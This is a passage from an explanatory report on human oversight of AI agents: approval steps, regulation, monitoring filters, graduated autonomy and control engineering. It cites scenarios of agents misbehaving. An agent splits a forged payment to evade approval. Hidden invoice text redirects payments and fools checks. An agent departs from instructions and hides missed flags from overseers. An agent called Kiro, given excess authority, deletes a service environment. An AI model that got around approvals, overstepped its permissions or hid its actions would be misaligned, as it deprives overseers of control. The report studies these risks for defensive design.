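1. **An explicit moral domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system *ought* to operate. The invoice agent can withhold money from a sole trader because of a 40p discrepancy, but the firm may decide that it shouldn't, and send such cases to the manager.
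2. **Compatible pictures of the task.** The human and the AI need to understand the task, and each other's limits, in ways that fit together. If the agent marks an invoice "matched" because two numbers agree, while the manager takes the word to mean that somebody inspected the panels, the manager will approve payments on a false assumption.
3. **Enough ability and authority.** People should be responsible only for what they have authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. In short, *responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*. A clerk with two hours to approve 300 payments has 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the clerk has the authority to refuse a payment but lacks the ability to judge it.
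4. **Links between human decisions and the system's actions.** Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it. The record of a bad payment would show who approved it, and also who raised the payment limit the month before.

The group developed these properties through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring. They did not test whether systems with the properties cause less harm, so the list is more useful as a guide to designing an approval step than as evidence that approval works. The third property is still a demanding standard, because it rules out any arrangement in which a firm makes someone responsible for decisions they have no time to consider.

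### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most important law on the subject is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers *high-risk* systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI used in policing or as a safety component of certain products. An agent that sifts job applications would probably count as high-risk, but one that pays suppliers probably wouldn't.

People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14, the overseer must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

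- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

The company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider, must make this possible by building the necessary measures into the system or identifying measures for the customer to put in place. Under Article 26, the customer, or deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the furniture maker bought a recruitment agent that gave no reasons for its rankings, the provider would have a problem under Article 14. If the agent explained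 its rankings well but the firm had an untrained intern check them, the firm would have a problem under Article 26.

Article 14 does not generally require approval before each action. A human on the loop, who watches the system and can override it, may be enough. It does require approval for remote biometric identification, where software identifies a person from a distance, for example by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Lawmakers thus required approval where a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

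These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, Article 22 of the data protection rules remains the stronger protection for many people in the EU.

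### Human judgment over weapons

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest for killing, but the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every attack. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that human judgment need not mean manual control of a weapon, and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

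The directive does require senior officials to review and approve most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. These officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, much as the furniture maker's board might approve the purchase of an invoice agent. They can't know who will be standing near a particular target two years later, and critics such as Asaro think the decision to attack that target matters most.

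Governments have not settled the question internationally. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

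### An agent that takes no for an answer

Requiring approval doesn't protect anyone if the agent can get around a refusal. Suppose a firm requires approval for payments above £10,000, and a manager rejects a forged invoice for £48,000. An agent trying to complete its task could split the bill into five payments of £9,600, none of which needs approval, and the forger would still receive the full amount.

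On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that addresses this kind of behaviour in the models it develops itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, the invoice agent would report that it could not pay the bill and leave the matter with the manager.

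The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Its rules take priority over individual users' preferences and particular tasks (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*). A model that followed the draft would therefore not treat a deadline as a reason to escape human control.

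Microsoft's draft code is so far only a statement of intent. The company had not used it in training when it published it, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. It is also unclear whether training can make a model follow such rules reliably. A careful firm would therefore also have its payment software add up all payments to the same account, so that an agent could not avoid approval by splitting a bill.

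### What the human can change

Two firms can mean very different things when they say that a human approves their agent's decisions. Chiodo and colleagues make the difference precise using a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They treat the human as the outside source and focus on how much the human's answers can change the result.

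They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results. A human may also stop the machine at any question, but a stop produces no result and so does not count as one. Let *x* be the task, *q* a question the machine asks, and *h(q)* the human's answer. There are then three main arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real questions. The machine produces a result *g(x)* that does not depend on the human, who can only let it through or stop it.
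- **Endpoint action** has one real question, at the end. The human's answer is the result: *h(q(x))*.
- **Involved interaction** has several real questions, perhaps with no fixed limit. The machine asks *q₁*, uses the answer *h(q₁)* to work out *q₂*, and continues, so that the result can depend on every answer.

| Arrangement | With the invoice agent | What the manager can correct | What the manager cannot correct |
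|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The agent prepares a payment, and the manager approves or refuses it | A payment that should not happen | The amount, the account, or the step that went wrong |
| Endpoint action | The agent offers several options, such as paying in full, paying part or using the old account, and the manager chooses | The final result, within the options on the screen | An earlier mistake that kept the right option off the list |
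| Involved interaction | The agent asks which order the invoice belongs to, then whether the new account is genuine, then whether to deduct for damaged panels | A mistake at any of these steps, before later work depends on it | Mistakes between the questions, or an answer that the agent ignores |

The ordinary approval button belongs in the lowest category, trivial monitoring. The manager who can only approve or refuse the £48,000 payment is doing trivial monitoring, even though the agent waits for the decision and the manager is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a machine can still be crucial for safety. Their ranking measures a person's influence over the result rather than how much harm the person can prevent. If the invoice is forged, for example, refusing the payment is enough to prevent the loss.

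Refusing an agent's action is less useful when doing nothing also causes harm. If a recruitment agent unfairly rejects a good applicant, a manager who can only stop the process leaves the applicant without a job. The manager needs the power to change the decision, and perhaps to learn which part of the application caused the agent's error. Chiodo and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to encourage involved interaction. They argue that current European rules focus on what the human does at the end, when it may be impossible to tell what went into a decision.

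Asking a person questions during a task can also make a decision manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) outcomes. A person could answer the questions in a few minutes but could never choose sensibly from a list of a million options, even though both methods can in theory produce the same results.

But more interaction makes it harder to say who is responsible. The manager's part is clear if they only approved the final payment, but if they answered six questions and the agent did some work after each, investigators may know every answer and still be unable to say which one led to the loss. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. The trade-off is awkward for advocates of approval, who want the human both to understand the decision and to answer for it. They can have both for a simple payment, but in a long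 collaboration they may have to accept shared responsibility.

### The approver as scapegoat

Critics of human approval say it often protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human approver can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, who then have less reason to fix what failed.

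The standard example is the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car, in Arizona in March 2018. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the final seconds from the official investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but was not designed to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing, and it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the least time a person needs to react.

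The driver was partly to blame. She had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, for most of the last six seconds. But she had also sat through 19 minutes of automated driving with nothing to do, and investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. The failure also involved the software, the design of the job and the warning system. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the law still held the employee liable and not the company.

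The same could happen at the furniture maker. A clerk approves 300 payments in an afternoon, one of them goes to a forger, and the firm dismisses the clerk for carelessness. The log records the clerk's name beside the payment, but not that the clerk had only 24 seconds to examine it, or that the manager had complained the week before about suppliers waiting for their money.

Defenders of approval can answer that this objection applies only to sham approval. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand and override a system, and Article 26 requires that they have competence, authority and support. The SCHUFA ruling shows that a court may disregard a human's apparent role in a decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would not hold the clerk fully responsible either, because the clerk has more responsibility than they are able to meet. If a firm cannot give its approver enough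 time and information, it should slow the agent down or stop claiming that a human decides.

This reply is sound in principle, but it offers approvers limited protection at present. The European duties on high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and they would not cover most invoice agents. They also govern how companies design and use a system, not who pays when someone sues for negligence.

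Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could borrow from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several firms, and nobody could prove which exposure had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. This meant victims could lose part of their compensation if a former employer had gone out of business. Within months, Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma and let victims claim the full amount from any employer at fault. Either approach would be better for the clerk. A court could divide the £48,000 between the vendor that sold an agent vulnerable to hidden text and the firm that allowed 24 seconds for a four-minute check, or let the supplier recover all of it from one of them.

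## The case for letting agents act and stepping in when needed

The companies that build agents or run platforms for them mostly want people to approve few actions in advance. They would let an agent work while a person watches and can interrupt, and would ask that person for a decision only where a mistake would be serious. They think most of an agent's actions don't need approval, and that human attention does more good when people save it for the few that do.

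### Too many steps to approve

A person who spent two minutes on each of the 90 tool calls in an average AgencyBench scenario would need three hours to approve them all, and most of the requests would be for harmless actions such as opening a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it impossible for humans to approve every step as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded.

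People using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to contribute more when they judge the direction of a job than when they approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. Most single actions probably deserve approval, so the 97% does not prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the permission checks switched off, so a developer that requires approval for everything may end up with users who check nothing.

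In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring individual and team subscribers to approve each agent action by default. A separate AI check now examines actions that could do damage and blocks the risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

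Developers have a commercial reason to favour this approach, since an agent that waits less gets more done. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check protects agents from hijacking.

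### Graduated autonomy

The usual name for this approach is graduated autonomy, which means giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, and less where its actions are risky or irreversible. It appears in Principle 10 of the companion report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus. The principle names four kinds of oversight, which an operator can combine. The furniture maker might divide its invoice agent's work like this:

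| Kind of oversight | Part of the agent's work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | The first payment to a new bank account | The firm may never get the money back |
| Live watching | Changes to the queue of payments due out at five o'clock | The manager can reverse a change until then |
| Batch review | Matching invoices to orders | A clerk can correct a day's matches together, before any payment |
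| AI-assisted review | Comparing hundreds of delivery notes with orders | No clerk has time to read them all, and a single mistake costs little |

The agent's autonomy can also depend on its record. The firm might approve every payment in the agent's first month, then let it pay invoices under £500 without approval if it has made no mistakes. Under Principle 10, developers should use performance data to decide when to relax approval, so that an agent's autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The companion report acknowledges that regulation has not caught up with the way companies grant and adjust autonomy.

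Practice has not caught up with the principle either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, the agents' freedom varied much more between developers than between activities. Under graduated autonomy, it should vary more between activities, because the risk depends mainly on the activity. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most had no record to justify giving an agent more freedom. The study recommends that teams agree on permissions so that these do not depend on individual habits.

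### Four reasons to stop and ask

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers the most concrete official guidance on when an agent should wait for a person. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary, and lists four triggers for approval:

- **High stakes.** The agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as medicine or law, or do something that may create legal liability.
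- **Irreversibility.** It is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour.** It opens a database outside the scope of its work, or chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user.** A user wants to approve purchases above a certain amount, for example, even if the organisation does not require it.

The £48,000 payment for oak panels meets the first two, and perhaps also the third if the supplier's account is new. A £90 payment for screws meets only the second. If the second alone is enough to require approval, the manager has to approve every payment the agent makes, and graduated autonomy saves no time on payments. So the firm still has to decide how much an irreversible mistake must cost before it is worth a person's attention.

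Unusual behaviour is the hardest trigger to build. A firm can list irreversible actions in advance, but to detect unusual actions, its software needs a baseline of normal behaviour. The trigger is still worth having because it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list.

Some evidence suggests that users draw similar lines themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with the agent OpenClaw and rated each on five-point scales. An email task with moderate stakes produced the sharpest drop in trust, to 3.10, and the strongest wish for approval, at 4.65. A task with higher stakes whose result the students could verify did not have this effect. *Assistant or Actor?* concludes that irreversible actions that other people will see make users warier than high stakes alone. This is only suggestive with 20 participants, and the study measured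 what users want rather than what would keep them safe.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. A yes or no is enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it, and a high-risk action can call for a written justification. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

The framework describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent applies such rules in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking permission. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, but a developer can permanently approve a type of command for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again. For example, it has to ask if the developer approved a command that fetches a page of documentation and the new command would also write an unexpected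 file.

### Designs from OpenAI and Amazon

The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the three-tier version of this approach that OpenAI built into Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf.

1. **Confirmation.** If a user wants new shoes, the agent searches for them and goes to the shop's checkout page alone, but asks the user before it completes the purchase. It does the same before it sends an email or deletes a calendar entry.
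2. **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as email, the user has to supervise. The agent pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and continues when they return.
3. **Refusal.** The agent declines some tasks entirely, including bank transfers and trades in stocks.

OpenAI says in its product announcement that the agent also hands the browser to the user when a password or payment details are needed, and stops recording the screen.

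Watch mode puts a human on the loop, and the software makes sure the human is there. It would probably have saved many of Summer Yue's emails, because the agent would have paused while she was away from the computer. The third tier would rule out the furniture maker's invoice agent.

OpenAI first tested the agent without these safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, such as emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the finished version asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. It refused 94% of the tasks in the third tier. OpenAI later reported that a newer version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that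 required it, and before every financial transaction in the test.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations removed about 90% of the risk from mistakes. That reduction depends on users reading what they confirm and on the model recognising when to ask, so one misunderstanding could cause both a bad action and a missing request. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on risk, rather than a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. Hidden text that redirects a payment could also cause such a model to classify the payment as routine. As a baseline, AWS suggests letting an agent read data without review, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

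Once an agent has stopped, a developer still has to decide what the person can do. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two options, using the example of an agent that books staff holidays. Suppose an employee with five days of leave left asks for three days off and accidentally gives a Sunday as the first day.

With *user confirmation*, the agent checks the balance, shows the request it is about to submit and offers two buttons, confirm and reject. The employee can reject the request and start again, but can't correct the date.

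With *return of control*, the agent checks the balance and prepares the request but does not submit it. It passes the details to the company's application, which displays them as a form. The employee changes Sunday to Monday, and the application submits the corrected request.

The second option takes more work to build and leaves a gap. If the employee changes three days to 100 after the agent has checked the balance, the leave system itself must reject the request. But this option gives the human real influence over the result. Chiodo and colleagues would class the confirm button as trivial monitoring. With return of control, the finance manager could replace a forged account number with the supplier's real one.

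### How people supervise Claude Code

The best evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. It drew on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from beginning to end, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents, which it could examine only one at a time. Anthropic's model Claude sorted the sessions and tool calls by features such as complexity and risk, and the researchers did not read them, to protect privacy.

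| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The first row compares people with fewer than 50 sessions and people with about 750. Anthropic's own figure is over 40%, though some accounts of the study give "more than half". Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt almost twice as often. Anthropic infers that they still oversee agents, but have moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in.

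The agent also stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to get approval or confirmation for an action 11% of the time. People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much.

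None of this shows whether users interrupted when they should have. A supervisor who interrupts 9% of turns might be attentive, or might complain about slowness and miss a deleted database. Telling the two apart would require counting the harmful actions that users let through, which Anthropic did not do. The company also warns that its agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

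The rise in interruptions also has possible explanations other than better oversight. New users who approve each step can reject a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because Claude Code required approval by default at the time, some of the change may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

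Agents are also easy to supervise in programming, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a developer can run the code and see if it works. The furniture maker's manager can't test a payment this way and has to ask the warehouse whether the panels arrived.

The evidence from the sample of other companies' agents is more mixed. A human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People may therefore be supervising agents least on the tasks that are hardest to judge. However, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

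Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The study supports the claim that experienced users prefer this approach, but it does not show that the approach is safer. It also leaves open how someone who isn't checking every action would know when to step in.

### Choosing what to flag

Many systems use a filter, which may be a set of rules or another AI model, to check each action and flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

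Suppose the invoice agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are harmful. The filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, so the manager receives 9 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones (0.05 × 9,990). Reviewing these 509 actions at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. The filter saves 95% of the review time but lets one harmful action through unreviewed.

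Only one in 57 of the filter's flags is a real problem, even though the filter seems accurate. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. Approval fatigue makes it hard for the manager to stay alert through dozens of false alarms for each real one.

The firm can move the filter's threshold, but it can't reduce both kinds of error at once without a better filter. With invented but plausible figures, the choice looks like this:

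| Setting | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (flags 70% of harmful, 1% of harmless) | 7 | 100 | 3.6 hours |
| Middle (90%, 5%) | 9 | 500 | 17 hours |
| Strict (99%, 20%) | 9.9 | 1,998 | 67 hours |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one takes about 6.7 hours of review for each additional harmful action in the pile, and moving from middle to strict takes about 55. If the manager's time is worth £40 an hour, each additional harmful action costs roughly £270 to find in the first case and £2,200 in the second. A forged invoice for £48,000 easily justifies the strict setting, but a misfiled delivery note doesn't justify even the middle one. The firm should therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of action.

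Designers of real filters face the same choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the furniture maker's filter had these error rates and every flag went to the manager, adding the second stage would cut review from 29 hours a month to 1.6 and let through about one more harmful action.

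Anthropic chose to use both stages, and normally returns a blocked action to the agent rather than to a person. It measured the 17% rate on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher rate.

A threshold also helps only if the filter ranks actions in roughly the right order. *READY or Not* (2026) states this condition formally. Each task receives a score *s*, and the system accepts the agent's work without review if *s* is at least the threshold *τ*. As *τ* rises, more work goes to people, and the success rate of the work that remains,

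*P(success | s ≥ τ)*,

should not fall. Suppose the score is the agent's own confidence, and hidden text in a forged invoice has made the agent completely confident. Raising the threshold then sends the manager hundreds of genuine invoices with smudged order numbers, while the forged one goes straight through. The review takes longer and the firm is no safer.

### A clean record and the rare case

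Critics of graduated autonomy object that an agent earns its freedom on routine work, which says little about how it will handle a rare case. Part of the problem is statistical. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates how much a run of successes can prove. If an agent fails with probability *ε* each time, independently, its chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. To rule out a failure rate of *ε* or more with 95% confidence, an operator needs enough successes to bring this chance down to 5%:

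*(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05*

Ruling out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 clean runs, and ruling out 0.5% takes 598. Ten clean runs prove very little. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the eleventh run still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Even 598 clean runs offer limited reassurance, because an agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 actions.

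The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If an invoice agent has paid 3,000 genuine invoices and never received a forged one, its record doesn't show how it would handle forgeries. OpenAI had this problem when it tested an automatic reviewer for its coding agent. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it received from the company's own staff. Their ordinary work contained too few dangerous situations to show how safe the reviewer was, so OpenAI had to add artificial ones.

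The record is even less informative if people were checking the work. If a clerk rejects the bad payments and the firm counts only those that went through, a clean record may reflect the clerk's work more than the agent's. A firm that relaxed its checks on the basis of that record would be doing so because the checks had worked. It can avoid this by counting the clerk's rejections as failures by the agent.

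Real failures fit the objection. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites Rabanser and colleagues, who evaluated 14 models over 18 months. The models became much more accurate but kept acting without the required authorisation or outside their limits. The researchers also examined three well-known failures. In each, the company had judged its agent capable before deployment, but the agent acted when a condition for the action was not met, and no test had covered this.

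Supporters of graduated autonomy reply that a good record should never remove the check on irreversible actions. AWS lets a reviewer give standing approval to a narrow, routine type of operation, but higher-risk operations either can't receive it or need it renewed at set intervals. The invoice agent could eventually be allowed to match invoices and query suppliers alone, but it would still need approval to pay a new account, however many payments it had handled correctly. Keeping every check forever is also dangerous. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that people switch to unattended operation once requests arrive faster than they can read them.

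This is a good answer where irreversible actions are rare. If they make up 0.8% of an agent's actions, as in Anthropic's sample, a person can review the 80 irreversible ones in every 10,000 in under three hours. It helps much less with an agent whose main job is to make payments, unless the firm first makes the payments reversible, for example by holding them until 5 p.m.

The reply also assumes that someone can recognise the irreversible step in advance. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details in the firm's records. Anyone can change them back, so the action passes without approval. Two weeks later, the agent pays £48,000 using the changed details, and a check that looks only for new accounts does not stop the payment because the account is already on file. To prevent this, the firm has to require approval for the change to the records as well, even though that change is harmless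 and reversible by itself.

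## The case for relying on limits and organisation

The £48,000 payment got past a check on new accounts because the agent had changed the supplier's bank details two weeks earlier. One remedy is to require another approval, but people who rely on limits and organisation would first ask why a single agent could both edit supplier records and pay suppliers. Accounts departments usually give those jobs to different people so that nobody can steal alone, and the rule protects the firm even when no one is paying attention. On this view, control comes from the whole arrangement of people, software and rules around an agent, and adding a person achieves little if the rest works badly.

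In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" with a "Tank Day" on 18 May, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took the slogan as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement, a boycott followed, and the company's chief executive lost the job. A generative AI tool had reportedly written the slogan. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, some of them signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A rule that restarted the approval process whenever the campaign's text changed might have prevented this, though adding an eighth approver probably would not have.

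### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, which fits this view. The goals have to be plausible, and achieving them can't be a foregone conclusion, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. This definition is broader than the ability to monitor an agent and intervene in time, because it starts from what the furniture maker wants. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directing each sheep. The firm could also lose control of its money even if its agent follows every instruction, because the instructions might no longer serve the firm.

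Control in this sense has four requirements, and the invoice agent could fail any of them.

The firm must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Suppose a consultant configured the agent in January to pay every invoice within ten days, which earned the firm a discount. In June a large customer goes bankrupt, and the firm needs to keep its cash for wages. The consultant has left, and nobody else knows where to find the ten-day rule. The agent keeps paying every invoice early, as configured, and the firm can't pay its staff.

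The firm also needs a working *control loop* of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails if the warehouse corrects its records only on Fridays, since the agent may then pay for panels that never arrived. Deciding fails if the manager sees a changed account number but follows a rule to trust any invoice with a matching order. Intervening fails if the manager's hold reaches the bank after the five o'clock payment run. The loop can fail even when people are present at all these points. Chin and colleagues describe someone who oversees an assembly process too complex for them to follow. Predictably, given the design of the job, the person is overwhelmed and does nothing, so the process runs as if they were absent.

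*Requisite variety*, an idea Ross Ashby developed in cybernetics in the 1950s, means having enough capacity and enough different responses to handle whatever the environment produces. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during office hours, so when an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. The furniture maker has the same weakness if its agent makes payments around the clock but only the day staff can hold one. It can also have too few staff for the volume of work. If 300 doubtful invoices arrive at the end of a month and each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all that week takes 100 hours, but two clerks working 35 hours each have only 70.

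A firm may also have capacity that it never uses. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice. If the software lets clerks hold any payment, but the manager discourages holds because suppliers complain, the firm has less variety than its software allows.

The parts of the arrangement must also have *aligned goals*. The American bank Wells Fargo allegedly rewarded staff so strongly for getting customers to open additional accounts that staff set up many fake ones. A firm that judges its payments team by how many invoices it closes could get a similar result. The vendor would tune the agent to close invoices, the clerks would stop raising queries, and doubtful invoices would be paid because that is the quickest way to close them.

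These requirements work better as a checklist than as a measurement. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, so two auditors could disagree about whether the furniture maker is in control. They also accept that one failure can fit several requirements. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather, which looks like a lack of variety. But NASA was also under pressure to launch often, so its goals of launching quickly and launching safely conflicted. The diagnosis matters because it determines whether the fix is a better seal or a different schedule.

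### Mapping how control could fail

Safety engineers have a more systematic method. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. It looks for causes in how the parts interact, since every part may work as its designers intended while the whole still does harm. Barrett and colleagues apply it to systems that contain AI. The furniture maker could follow its four steps for the invoice agent:

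1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states that can lead to them. The loss here is money the firm can't recover. One hazard is a pending payment to an account that nobody has confirmed.
2. Draw the control structure. The manager is the controller, and the agent with its payment software is the controlled process. The manager acts through the hold command and gets feedback from the payment list and the log.
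3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Trace the causes of each unsafe action through the structure.

At step three, engineers ask the same questions about every control action. For the manager's power to hold a payment, the answers might look like this:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The manager lets a forged invoice through because the log says "matched" |
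| It happens when it shouldn't | The manager holds a genuine payment, and the supplier stops delivering |
| It comes at the wrong time | The hold reaches the bank after the payment run |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The hold lapses after 24 hours, and the payment goes out on a Saturday |

Few people would think of the lapsed hold without a prompt, which is the main attraction of the method.

Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an agent to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. Staff check samples of its work and adjust its instructions. In one path to disaster, they tell the agent always to flag a particular term. The term is common in harmless messages, and flagging it would produce more alarms than the staff can review, so the agent stops. The staff notice the missing flags in a sample and force the agent to comply, and real threats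 may then go unread among the false alarms.

The sample check and the correction both worked in this case, but the correction made matters worse because the staff misunderstood why the agent had departed from its instructions. STPA calls this a flawed process model, meaning that the staff had a wrong picture of the system they controlled. A second reviewer with the same picture would not have helped. The agency would do better to let the agent report when an instruction will overload the staff, and leave the decision to them. Letting the agent overrule instructions whenever it has a reason would be unwise. In another scenario, the agent picks up misinformation from the internet, treats one group as harmless whatever its members write, and hides the missing flags from the people who check samples.

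Barrett and colleagues don't claim that STPA finds every hazard, and didn't compare it with other methods. Their catalogue of causes covers a human controller and an AI system already in operation. It leaves out malicious outsiders and harmful interactions between agents, so a firm that used only the catalogue could miss the forger who hides text in an invoice.

### What the limits consist of

Once the firm knows how control could fail, it can set limits, and it should enforce them outside the model, where hidden text can't change them. The most general rule is *least privilege*, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent has to read invoices, orders and warehouse records, and to propose payments. It doesn't need to edit supplier records or change its own spending cap. Chin and colleagues cite an agent called Kiro, which had more authority than anyone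 had meant to give it. In December 2025 it deleted and rewrote the environment of an Amazon cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

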